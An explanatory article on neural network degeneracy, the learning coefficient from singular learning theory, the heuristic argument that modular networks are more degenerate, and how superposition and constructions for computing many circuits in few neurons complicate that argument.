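# Superposition and the claim that modular neural networks are more degenerate

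## What do degeneracy, modularity and superposition mean in a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that engineers tune by training the network on data. Degeneracy means that different parameter settings can give the same function, or nearly the same one. Modularity means that the network divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. Superposition means that a layer represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions, so many of these properties share neurons and interfere with one another.

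Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate parameters. According to an argument based on this theory, modular networks are, all else equal, more degenerate than others, so training should tend to produce them. Superposition complicates this argument because parts of a network that share neurons may not interact weakly. Judging how serious this problem is requires a way to measure degeneracy.

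### Loss landscapes and free directions

A network's loss is a number that measures how badly it does on its data. Each possible setting of the network's N parameters is a point in an N-dimensional space. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss at each point as its height. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts somewhere on that surface and takes many small steps downhill.

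Many different settings of a neural network's weights can share the lowest loss, so the bottom of the loss landscape is not a single point like the base of a bowl. For example, a neuron with the ReLU activation function passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If all the weights leading into the neuron are doubled and all those leading out of it are halved, the network computes the same output as before on every input. Other equivalences depend on the data. If two neurons in a layer have the same output on every training example, each neuron in the next layer responds only to the sum of the two weights it places on them, so one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count one such freedom for every neuron in the next layer.

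A free direction is a direction in parameter space along which the network's function does not change. Equal loss does not guarantee this, since two networks can make different mistakes that average out to the same loss. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original over the training data. It is zero exactly when the two networks give the same outputs on all of that data.

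Moving along one free direction can sometimes stop another from being free. This does not happen in a model with three parameters and the loss L = w₁². The loss does not depend on w₂ or w₃, so when w₁ = 0, changing either or both of them keeps the loss at zero. These two free directions span a plane and are non-interacting, meaning that moving along one leaves the other free.

Free directions can also interact. With two parameters and the loss L = w₁²·w₂², changing either parameter alone from (0, 0) leaves the loss at zero, but changing both to 1 raises it to 1. After a step along one axis, the other direction is no longer free. The settings with zero loss therefore form a one-dimensional cross rather than a two-dimensional plane. Counting the free directions at (0, 0) would give the same result for the cross as for the plane, so the theory uses a different measure.

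### The learning coefficient

What it counts is volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks, so does this volume, and the learning coefficient λ is the exponent that fixes how fast:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

When λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so many settings remain nearly as good as the best one. Watanabe's coefficient covers the whole parameter space. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricts the volume to the neighbourhood of a single solution. This local version is the one needed for a particular trained network.

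For one parameter with L = w², the settings within tolerance form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. For L = w₁² + w₂² they form a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε, and λ is 1. With k parameters of this kind the disc becomes a k-dimensional ball with a volume proportional to ε^(k/2). A parameter that has no effect on the loss only multiplies the volume by a constant and leaves the exponent alone. If N_free of a network's N parameters are free and the rest each contribute a quadratic term, then

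λ = ½ (N − N_free)

which is half the number of parameters that matter. Bushnaq and colleagues accordingly define the effective parameter count as 2λ. Exact values from a toy network fit this way of counting. The network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) squeezes six inputs through two dimensions, and a solution that represents all six pins down three more parameters than one that represents five. Its λ is 8.5 against 7.

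The two small landscapes differ in how many degrees of freedom their two free directions give. For L = w₁², the effective parameter count is 1 out of a nominal 3, which leaves two degrees of freedom. For the cross, the area within tolerance inside the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε is 1/2, as it was for a single quadratic parameter, and the logarithm is a slower correction that the full theory tracks with a second number, the multiplicity. The effective count is therefore 1 out of a nominal 2, so the two free directions give only one degree of freedom. Intermediate cases also exist. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) uses the loss w₁²·w₂⁴, for which λ is 1/4. The effective count is then 1/2, so the two free directions give one and a half degrees of freedom.

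At the centre of the cross, every second derivative of the loss is zero, so someone who looked only at the Hessian (the matrix of those derivatives) would wrongly conclude that no parameter matters. In general, half the rank of the Hessian gives only a lower bound on λ.

Furman and Lau also interpret λ as a measure of complexity in terms of information, because specifying a parameter setting that meets a small tolerance takes about λ more bits each time the tolerance is halved. For most networks, nobody can calculate λ exactly. Lau and colleagues introduced an estimator that samples parameter settings around the trained solution, using gradient steps with added noise, and converts the average rise in loss into an estimate of λ. Furman and Lau checked the estimator against known values in deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, and found close agreement at sizes up to 100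 million parameters.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The reason to expect low λ in trained networks is Watanabe's free energy formula. For a neighbourhood of a solution with loss L per data point, after n data points, the leading terms are

F ≈ n·L + λ log n

where the free energy F is minus the logarithm of the total probability that Bayesian learning assigns to the neighbourhood, before normalisation. Bayesian learning weights every parameter setting by how well it predicts the data, so a neighbourhood gains from having many settings that still fit. When two neighbourhoods have equal loss the n·L terms cancel, and the one with the lower λ has the lower free energy and hence the larger share of the probability.

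Among solutions with equal loss, the preference for more degenerate ones is strong. A difference of 1 in λ multiplies the relative weight by roughly n, so after a thousand data points the more degenerate solution has about a thousand times the weight, ignoring constants. If the losses differ by a fixed amount, the better-fitting solution outweighs a more degenerate one with enough data, because the n·L term grows faster than log n.

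But large networks are trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Gradient descent moves a single point in parameter space toward lower loss, and the claim that it also ends up in regions of low λ is a conjecture. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls this a central open question. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also distinguishes Bayesian learning in small models, where experiments have confirmed the theory, from ordinary training, where the connection to the theory is conjectural.

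There is some evidence for the conjecture. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, the estimated λ fell and accuracy on fresh images rose. This shows that the settings of gradient descent affect λ, but not that gradient descent weights solutions as the free energy formula does. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied an idealised form of noisy gradient descent that moves along the set of zero-loss solutions. He derived a candidate for its behaviour at small learning rates, in which the process drifts toward regions of lower λ, with a pull that grows without limit close to them. He did not prove that the process converges to this candidate. The result also assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and that the loss function meets a smoothness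 condition, which ReLU networks do not. Any prediction about training that rests on λ, including the one about modularity, needs the conjecture to hold at least roughly.

### The loss cutoff

λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, where only exact degeneracy counts. But training stops after finitely many steps and leaves a network that implements some algorithm plus some noise. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore choose a nonzero loss cutoff ε and treat two parameter settings whose loss differs by less than ε as the same solution. The exponent at that scale, λ(ε), is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. They formally define the effective parameter count as 2λ(ε), computed on the behavioural loss.

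The choice of cutoff can change the answer, as a model with one parameter shows. Let the loss be

L = c²w² + w⁴

with c much smaller than 1. The two terms are equal when w = c, and each is then c⁴, so the change of regime lies near ε = c⁴. At coarser cutoffs the quartic term dominates. The settings within tolerance run from about −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and the learning coefficient is 1/4. At finer cutoffs the quadratic term takes over, the interval has a length of about 2√ε/c, and the coefficient is 1/2. With c = 0.1 the crossover sits near 0.0001. At a cutoff of 0.01 the coefficient is about 0.26, at a cutoff of one in a million it is about 0.495, and at w = c exactly it passes through 1/3.

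So the same parameter counts as roughly half a parameter or as a whole one, depending on the cutoff ε. How to choose ε is an open problem. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing it to suit the question being studied. For several networks that differ only in their random starting point, for instance, the variation between them might set the scale. The choice matters for superposition because the disturbances superposition causes are often small and may fall below the cutoff.

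### Features, circuits and modules

For each input, a layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, called the layer's activations. This list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to find. They treat a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

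A circuit is a part of the network's computation that carries out one task. It is defined by what it computes, regardless of which neurons it uses. A module is a group of activations and weights that interacts strongly within itself and weakly with the rest of the network. Two circuits with unrelated tasks can use the same neurons, in which case they may not be separate modules. The modularity argument is about modules. If two parts of a network barely interact, a free direction in one should seldom interfere with a free direction in the other the way the two arms of the cross do.

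### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features in a layer of two neurons, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, and then to reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

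Superposition causes interference, the unwanted effect of one feature on another that shares its neurons or directions. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if two neighbours are active at full strength, Levine calculates that reading off the first returns 1.31 instead of 1. The network can tolerate this when features are sparse, because neighbours are then seldom active together and the activation function can filter out weak false signals. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A layer can also compute in superposition, carrying out more operations on features than it has neurons.

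A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition guarantees such neurons because there are more features than neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model with 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels.

Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. The first feature raises both neurons equally, while the second raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions are perpendicular, so they don't interfere with each other, and there are no more features than dimensions. The features are only rotated relative to the neurons, a case that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes from superposition. Features can also share neurons by accident.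 Lecomte and colleagues, whose work is summarised in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), showed mathematically that random starting weights can cause this even when there are more neurons than features.

A neuron sometimes looks polysemantic because the observer has misidentified its feature. One that fires for both the bank of a river and a bank that lends money may simply encode the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the neurons that two senses of a word share to this cause, so the usual measures can overstate superposition. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained model. A network full of polysemantic neurons might therefore have a great deal of interference between its features, or very little.

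## Why would weakly interacting modules make a network more degenerate?

Bushnaq and colleagues presented the modularity argument, which they call heuristic, at a 2024 ICML machine learning workshop. They start from the free directions inside an ordinary layer, then work out when a change in one part of a network stops a direction in another part from being free.

### Where free directions come from

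Each weight between two neighbouring layers carries the activation of one earlier neuron to one later neuron. A small change in the weight alters the network's output in proportion to that activation times the derivative of the output with respect to the later neuron's input. These derivatives form the Jacobian. A combination of weight changes has no effect on the output if either the activations or the derivatives cancel on every training input.

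Activations cancel when they are linearly dependent, meaning that some fixed weighted sum of them is zero on all the data. The simplest case is two neurons with identical outputs. Each linear dependence gives one free direction for each neuron in the later layer, so a layer of 100 neurons has 100 free directions per dependence. These directions don't interact with each other, because moving any distance along them leaves the later neurons' inputs exactly the same.

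Exact dependence is rare in trained networks, so the loss cutoff ε matters. If the activations vary along some direction with a root-mean-square size of σ, changing a weight on that direction by δ raises the loss by roughly σ²δ². When σ is at most √ε, the weight can move by about 1 before this increase reaches ε, and Bushnaq and colleagues count it as free. With a cutoff of 0.0001, that covers any direction where σ is 0.01 or less.

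Jacobians can also be linearly dependent, in which case some combination of the later neurons' inputs has no first-order effect on the output. Each linear dependence gives one apparently free direction for each neuron in the earlier layer, but some of these directions may change the output over a larger step. For example, if a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, changing either set alone does nothing, but changing both alters the output, as in the cross-shaped landscape described earlier.

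The two counts also overlap. Suppose two layers of 100 neurons have ten dependences among the activations and ten among the Jacobians. After a change of coordinates, ten columns and ten rows of the 100-by-100 weight matrix are free. That frees 1,900 weights, not 2,000, because 100 of them lie in both a free row and a free column.

The remaining source of freedom is ReLU neurons that switch on and off together. If several neurons are active on exactly the same inputs, they act on the data like part of a linear layer. Their incoming weights can be mixed using positive coefficients, and their outgoing weights can be changed to undo the mixing. A block of s such neurons therefore has s² free directions. Every ReLU neuron can already be rescaled, which accounts for s of these, so a block of three neurons has nine free directions instead of three. If the inputs to the block span fewer than s dimensions,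 the number of free directions to add here is the square of that smaller dimension, because the rest are already counted under dependent activations. If a whole layer switches together, its two weight matrices act as one, and the layer adds almost nothing to the effective parameter count.

Bushnaq and colleagues offer these sources of degeneracy as a starting point and expect real networks to have others. They also propose a change of coordinates to remove degeneracy from a network. *Dead Directions* (2026) points out that this change removes the freedom due to dependent activations and Jacobians but not the freedom due to synchronised neurons.

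### Two modules with nothing between them

Suppose a network consists of two parallel modules, M₁ and M₂, each with its own inputs, outputs and parameters, and all weights between them are zero. The behavioural loss is a sum of squared differences over the outputs, so it splits into L₁, which depends only on M₁'s parameters, and L₂, which depends only on M₂'s.

For a sum of this kind, the learning coefficients add. *Bayesian Generalization Error of Poisson Mixture and Simplex Vandermonde Matrix Type Singularity* (2019) lists this among the standard rules from Watanabe's book. Comparing volumes explains why. If the total loss is below ε, so are L₁ and L₂, and if L₁ and L₂ are both below ε/2, the total is below ε. So the volume of acceptable settings for the whole network lies between V₁(ε/2)·V₂(ε/2) and V₁(ε)·V₂(ε). Both products shrink as ε^(λ₁ + λ₂), so the whole volume does too.

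The effective parameter counts and the degrees of freedom also add. If M₁ has 300 degrees of freedom and M₂ has 200, the pair has 500.

A connection can reduce this total. Let a weight u₁ in M₁ produce an activation v = u₁x that M₁'s own output does not use, and let a weight u₂ in M₂ multiply the input M₂ receives from v. Both weights are zero. With no connection, u₁ and u₂ can change in any combination without changing the output, which gives two degrees of freedom. With a connection of strength w, M₂'s output gains a term w·u₁·u₂·x. If x² averages 1, the loss is w²u₁²u₂², which is the cross and has only one degree of freedom.

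### Variables that one module reads from another

Bushnaq and colleagues call an activation like v a mediating variable, because M₁ affects M₂ through it. There may be several, v₁ to vₘ. A free direction in M₁ can interact with M₂'s free directions only if it changes at least one of these variables on some of the data, because otherwise it cannot affect anything in M₂.

To count only the safe directions, they add a penalty to M₁'s loss for every change in a mediating variable:

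L₁,C = L₁ + Σᵢ mean over the data of (vᵢ(θ₁, x) − vᵢ(θ₁*, x))²

Here θ₁ stands for M₁'s parameters and θ₁* for their trained values. L₁,C is the constrained loss, which is never smaller than L₁. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) proves in general form that a larger loss function never has a lower learning coefficient. So each added variable either raises M₁'s effective parameter count or leaves it unchanged.

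How much freedom a variable removes depends on how M₁ computes it and whether M₁ also uses it for its own output. Suppose v is a weighted sum of 50 independent inputs. If M₁ doesn't otherwise use v, the penalty fixes all 50 weights, which would otherwise be free. The penalty removes little or no freedom if M₁ must compute v for its own output, because the original loss already constrains those weights.

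Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that, with the connecting weights held at their trained values, the network's effective parameter count is twice the sum of the learning coefficients of L₁,C and L₂. That figure is better read as an upper bound. In the small example, now with u₁, u₂ and w all equal to 1, the output of M₂ is u₁u₂x. Doubling u₁ while halving u₂ leaves the output unchanged, so the two weights amount to one effective parameter. The formula gives two, because the constrained loss fixes u₁ and L₂ fixes u₂. It overcounts because M₂ can compensate for a change in v, which the constrained loss doesn't allow.

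When M₂'s output varies smoothly with v, the total loss is still at most a constant times L₁,C + L₂, so the rule about larger loss functions applies. Connected modules can therefore be more degenerate than the constrained loss implies, which makes the advantage of separating them smaller.

### What one link costs

In real networks some connections are strong and others barely matter. The effect of a change in v on the loss is scaled by w², where w is the strength of the connection, so a weak connection should constrain the parameters less than a strong one.

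Suppose that a link of strength 1 removes γ̃ degrees of freedom. It then multiplies the volume of acceptable settings by ε^(γ̃/2), since the exponent of the volume is half the effective parameter count. With a link of strength w, the loss stays below ε as long as the mean squared change in v stays below ε/w². The constraint on v is the same as before but with a looser tolerance, and the volume factor becomes (ε/w²)^(γ̃/2). Setting this equal to ε^(γ/2) and solving for γ gives the cost of the link:

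γ = (1 − 2 log w / log ε)·γ̃

The cost is zero when w equals √ε. When w is smaller, Bushnaq and colleagues treat the modules as unconnected, because changing v by its full typical size then raises the loss by less than the cutoff. For a variable with γ̃ = 1 and a cutoff of 0.0001, where √ε is 0.01, the costs are as follows.

| Link strength w | Allowed change in v (root mean square) | Volume shrinks by a factor of | Cost γ |
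|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If two links constrain M₁ independently, the factors by which they shrink the volume multiply, so the logarithms of those factors add. Two links with w = 0.1 shrink the volume by a factor of 10 × 10 = 100, the same as one link with w = 1. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose finding modules by dividing the network so that the sum of log(w/√ε) over the links between parts is as small as possible. Apollo Research's *The Local Interaction Basis* describes this measure as preliminary.

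The comparison depends on the cutoff. At ε = 0.000001, a link of 0.1 contributes two thirds of γ̃, so two of them contribute more than one link of 1. A link of 0.01, which contributed nothing at the coarser cutoff, now contributes a third of γ̃. As ε goes to zero, the contribution of every nonzero link approaches the full γ̃.

This formula also doesn't match the definition of the effective parameter count at a finite cutoff, which is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε. The factor (ε/w²)^(γ̃/2) has the same slope for every fixed w above √ε, so under that definition a link with w = 0.1 adds as much to the count as a link with w = 1, and two such links add twice as much. The formula instead matches the ratio log V(ε) / log ε. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (2023) gives the limit of this ratio as another expression for λ. The slope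 and the ratio agree only in the limit as ε goes to zero.

The ratio is better for predicting which solution Bayesian learning favours. After n data points, the weight of a neighbourhood depends roughly on its volume at a cutoff near 1/n, and a weak link reduces that volume less than a strong one. So the formula is a reasonable measure of how much a link reduces a neighbourhood's weight, though not of the change in effective parameter count as Bushnaq and colleagues define it.

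Adding up the increases in effective parameter count also requires the constraints to be independent, which Bushnaq and colleagues expect to be rare. If two mediating variables are copies of each other, links of 0.1 from each act like a single link of about 0.14. Together they increase the count by 0.58γ̃, while their separate increases add up to γ̃. The sum can also be too low. Suppose M₁'s own loss is a²b², where a and b are the two mediating variables and both are zero. This loss has an effective parameter count of 1. Fixing a alone doesn't increase the count, because a² also has a count of 1, and the same holds for b. Fixing both gives a² + b² and raises the count to 2.

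### The weights between modules

All of this holds the weights between modules fixed. Freezing some weights and measuring the degeneracy of the others is an established technique. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes a "weight-refined" learning coefficient that does this for transformers, the networks behind language models. But training also changes the weights between modules, and there are many of them. If a network with layers of 100 neurons divides into two equal modules, 5,000 of the 10,000 weights in each matrix run between the modules. With four equal modules, 7,500 do.

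Releasing K frozen weights raises the effective parameter count by at most K. Moving these weights changes the outputs at most in proportion to the size of the move, so the full loss is at most a constant times the sum of the frozen loss and the K squared changes. By the sum rule, λ then increases by at most K/2. Since the nominal parameter count also rises by K, the number of degrees of freedom cannot fall.

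This part of the argument therefore holds for a modular network taken alone, which has at least as many degrees of freedom as its modules combined. It doesn't establish that a modular network has more than a non-modular one, because the weights it leaves out may contribute anywhere from zero to thousands of degrees of freedom in either network, while a link between modules may remove only a few. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they cannot conclude that networks with more separated modules reliably have lower effective parameter counts.

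### All else equal

Even a complete count would only show that modularity increases degeneracy when everything else stays the same, as Bushnaq and colleagues say. Other things often would not stay the same. Suppose two tasks both need an intermediate quantity that takes 500 effective parameters to compute. Two fully separate modules must each compute it, using 1,000 in total. If one module computes it and passes it to the other, the network uses 500 plus the parameters for the link, which may be few because the first module needs the quantity anyway. If the link takes fewer than 500, the less modular network is more degenerate.

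Modular solutions might also fit the data worse, or there might be none with low loss. Under the free energy formula, if a modular solution's λ is 10 lower than a rival's, that offsets about 138 units of additional total loss after a million data points, or 0.00014 per point. If its loss per point exceeds the rival's by more than that, Bayesian learning favors the rival.

Non-modular solutions could also be far more numerous. Bushnaq and colleagues allow that the networks with the lowest loss and lowest effective parameter count might typically be non-modular, though they know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks should have this advantage. One possible reason is that sharing neurons between circuits lets a network of fixed size do more.

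### Evidence since 2024

No one seems to have since published a proof or direct test of the claim. The closest later work is *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026), by Matveev, Esser and colleagues, including Bushnaq. They ranked directions in parameter space by how sharply the behavioural loss curves along them, and counted how many of the top directions they had to keep to recover a trained network's performance.

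In their main experiment, small ReLU networks with 3 to 20 hidden neurons learned to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with 10 hidden neurons. While the learner was narrower than the teacher, each added neuron, which brings 21 parameters, required about 10.8 more directions. Past the teacher's width, each added neuron required only 1.7 more, so most of the excess capacity went into degeneracy. On handwritten digits, where the width the task requires is unknown, the number of required directions kept rising roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

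Three standard methods of deleting weights or whole neurons kept more parameters than this count of directions, so the redundancy was not located in particular removable neurons. Matveev and colleagues drew the teacher's weights at random, so the task had no modules to find, and they did not compare modular with non-modular learners. Their results support the view that trained networks have many spare degrees of freedom, but do not show whether modules add more.

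*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that modularity appears when training includes a penalty motivated by noise. This result can't separate any effect of degeneracy from the effect of the penalty. A direct test would train modular and non-modular networks to the same loss on the same task, then estimate λ for both with every weight free to move.

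### Dividing a layer into modules

Before counting, Bushnaq and colleagues assign every activation direction in the network to one module or the other. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of online notes, gives an example where this is hard. A language model represents a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional space whose axes are attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits read the animals' directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read the attribute directions, and circuits that deal with houses or economies also use the direction for size.

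Each animal's direction is a combination of the fifty attributes, so the space can't be divided into one set of directions for the animal circuits and another for the attribute circuits. Bushnaq tentatively guesses that such cases are very common in language models, because there is little reason for the circuits in a layer to share a set of coordinates.

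## How can a network run more circuits than its neurons seem to allow?

A fifty-dimensional layer can represent a thousand animals because storing sparse features takes little space. Computing with them takes much more, so a layer can hold far fewer circuits than feature directions.

### Storing features and computing with them

A layer of D neurons can give each feature a direction whose entries are all +1/√D or −1/√D, with random signs. The overlap between two such directions is a sum of D small random terms, which mostly cancel. A standard probability bound guarantees that about e^(Dδ²/4) directions can coexist with no overlap above δ. Doubling the width squares this number, so with δ = 0.2, a layer of 1,000 neurons has room for about 22,000 directions and a layer of 2,000 neurons has room for about 485 million.

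Features that are absent from an input cause no interference, so a layer can store this many as long as few are active at once. Idle circuits can still interfere, because their weights stay in the network's weight matrices on every input. If noise reaches the neurons of an idle circuit, its weights can process the noise and pass it on. Thousands of idle circuits can therefore disturb the few that are active, so the total number of circuits matters as well as the number active at once. Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that about log m neurons can store m features, but computing m features takes at least about √m neurons.

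### Computing the AND of every pair

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied a simple task of this kind, computing the logical AND of every pair of m yes-or-no features. They count an AND as computed if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, the read-off, is within ε of the correct value (0 or 1) on every input. This is stricter than the standard in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which pass each read-off through a ReLU and minimise the average error, so they can still have large errors on rare inputs.

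Suppose a layer has to compute the AND of every pair of 1,000 binary features, which makes 499,500 pairs. One neuron per pair would be enough, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals 1 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. But if only a few features are active on any input, far fewer neurons are enough.

In Hänni and colleagues' construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. A neuron that reads features A and B fires when both are active, but also when any other pair in its subset is active. The read-off for A and B is the average output of all the neurons that read both. Their subsets otherwise differ, so few of them fire falsely on the same input.

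Suppose the layer has 1,000 neurons and each neuron reads each of the 1,000 features with probability 0.1. A neuron then reads about 100 features, which make 4,950 pairs, and about ten neurons read any given pair. Suppose only features A, B and C are active. The neurons that read both A and B output 1, or 2 if they also read C, so they average about 1.1. The neurons that read A and a given inactive feature fire only if they also read B or C, so they average about 0.2. The neurons that read two given inactive features fire only if they also read at least two of A, B and C, so they average about 0.03. A threshold of one half on these averages separates the pairs in which both features are active from the rest.

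Ten neurons per pair are too few for this to be reliable. By chance, about 20 of the 499,500 pairs would have no neuron, and others would have several false alarms among only a few neurons. Hänni and colleagues therefore set the probability to log²m/√D, which gives each pair about log⁴m neurons. When z features are active, the error is then at most about z²·log²m/√D, ignoring constants. For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error, the number of neurons has to grow only as a power of log m.

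They also prove that a layer with random weights, as in an untrained network, computes all the pairwise ANDs in this sense. The read-off for the AND of A and B adds the outputs of the neurons where the two features' weights have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. When both features are active, the inputs to the same-sign neurons vary more widely than the inputs to the others, so their average output after the ReLU is larger. Being able to read the AND of two features from a trained network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

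### Passing the answers to the next layer

So far, each input feature has had its own input to the layer. In a deep network, a layer's inputs are in superposition, so its neurons have to read features from overlapping directions. Hänni and colleagues show that about √m neurons are enough for a single layer with such inputs, but its outputs contain errors that can grow exponentially over many layers. They therefore add an error-correcting layer after each AND layer, which raises the required width to about m^(2/3).

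The correcting layer reads every feature and writes it onto a random set of about √D neurons, with weights of +1 or −1. Each neuron therefore receives about m/√D features. Nearly all of them are inactive, but the read-off for each still has an error of about 1/√D. Because the errors have random signs, their sum grows as the square root of their number, and the total error on a neuron is about

√(m/√D) · (1/√D) = √m / D^(3/4)

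A staircase function made of several ReLUs then rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number, which removes any error smaller than 1/3. This requires D^(3/4) to be larger than √m, so D must be larger than about m^(2/3). With a million features, m^(2/3) is 10,000, but at that width the typical error is 1 and rounding fails. With 100,000 neurons the typical error is 0.18, and rounding usually succeeds. The theorem's logarithmic factors account for the extra width.

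After rounding, the main remaining error comes from neurons that several active features share. This error is again about 1/√D, so the next layer receives inputs with little error. By alternating AND layers with correcting layers, a network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)·z² can compute any logical circuit of width m and depth L on all but a negligible share of inputs, as long as at most z values are active at each step.

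These results are asymptotic and cover only sparse yes-or-no features. It is uncertain whether trained networks correct errors like this. Hänni and colleagues cite weak evidence that they do, from an experiment on the language model GPT-2 Small in which small changes to the activations barely affected the output.

### A limit from counting

Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound from the fact that a network's parameters must specify what it computes. Suppose one architecture can compute any ordered list of m' pairwise ANDs, depending on its parameters. A fixed set of m' ANDs can be ordered in m'! ways, and each order needs a different parameter setting. Parameters described by B bits can take at most 2^B settings, so B must be at least log₂(m'!), which is about m' log m'.

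If each parameter takes a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least about m' log m' parameters. If the parameters form a few square weight matrices between layers of D neurons, D must be at least about √(m' log m'). For a million ANDs, log₂(m'!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, a single weight matrix would need at least 2.3 million entries, so D would have to be at least about 1,520. D neurons can compute at most about D²/log D features.

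The bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network gets some inputs wrong. For a network that errs on a fraction ε of the inputs, Adler and Shavit consider only orderings that differ from each other on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. An observer can then still tell which ordering the network is computing, just as a receiver can correct errors in a message sent with an error-correcting code. Enough such orderings exist to give a bound of the same form.

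If the outputs can come in any order, the bound weakens to about m' bits for a network that makes some errors and computes at most half of all possible pairs. The upper limit on the number of features is still roughly quadratic in the number of neurons.

The bound also applies to a family of tasks as a whole, not to each task in it. Computing all the pairwise ANDs is a single task, so the parameters don't have to specify which task to perform. That is why Hänni and colleagues can do it with so few neurons in one layer. The read-off weights select particular ANDs and put them in particular places, and the neuron count doesn't include those weights.

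Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the bound. It uses about √m'·log m' neurons and a constant number of layers, and makes no errors when at most two inputs are active. For each AND, they choose a random set of neurons, each with a bias of −1, and connect both of the AND's inputs to every neuron in the set. These neurons fire when both inputs are active, and the next layer averages their outputs.

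Under this scheme, an input that appears in many ANDs would write to too much of the layer, because it would need a separate set of neurons for each one. For inputs in more than m'^(1/4) ANDs, which is about 32 when m' is a million, the construction instead gives each input one random set that all its ANDs reuse, as Hänni and colleagues do. Allowing v inputs to be active at once multiplies the number of neurons by about v·2^v·log m.

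### Whole circuits in one network

A network that only computes ANDs is a special case. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* (2024) describes how to put T small networks, each doing an arbitrary task, into one larger network. This works if only a few of the small networks receive a nonzero input at a time and each can tolerate some noise.

The construction copies each neuron of each small network onto many neurons of a large one. Each large neuron serves several small networks, so its value is wrong when more than one of them uses it at once. The large network recovers each small neuron's value by averaging over all its copies, few of which are wrong at the same time. Most of the construction's error comes instead from overlap between the small networks' activations in the residual stream, the list of activations that each layer reads from and adds to.

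Apollo Research concluded that the number of small circuits a large network can hold is roughly proportional to its number of weights, not neurons. The circuits can run in series, with later ones taking the outputs of earlier ones as inputs, and can spread over layers in different ways. Their internal representations don't have to be sparse or consist of one-dimensional features.

The error estimate was right for one layer but wrong for deeper networks, where noise grows much faster from layer to layer than the original calculation allowed. In August 2025, Apollo Research added a note saying that some of the mathematics was wrong, though not in a way that changed the main conclusions much.

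Without noise suppression, the error grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) at each layer, where d is the width of each circuit. Td/D is the number of circuit neurons per neuron in the large network. It exceeds 1 whenever the circuits don't all fit on separate neurons, so the error grows exactly when the network uses superposition.

### The corrected construction

A corrected construction from June 2025 stops this growth. Each circuit is a small ReLU network of width d, with a d-by-d weight matrix wₜ in each layer. The weight matrix of the large network is a sum with one term per circuit:

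W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ

Here Uₜ recovers circuit t's activations from the previous layer by averaging over the copies of each of the circuit's neurons. The circuit's weights wₜ then act on these activations, and Eₜ writes each result onto S neurons in the next layer. The large network applies all T terms to every input, whichever circuits are active.

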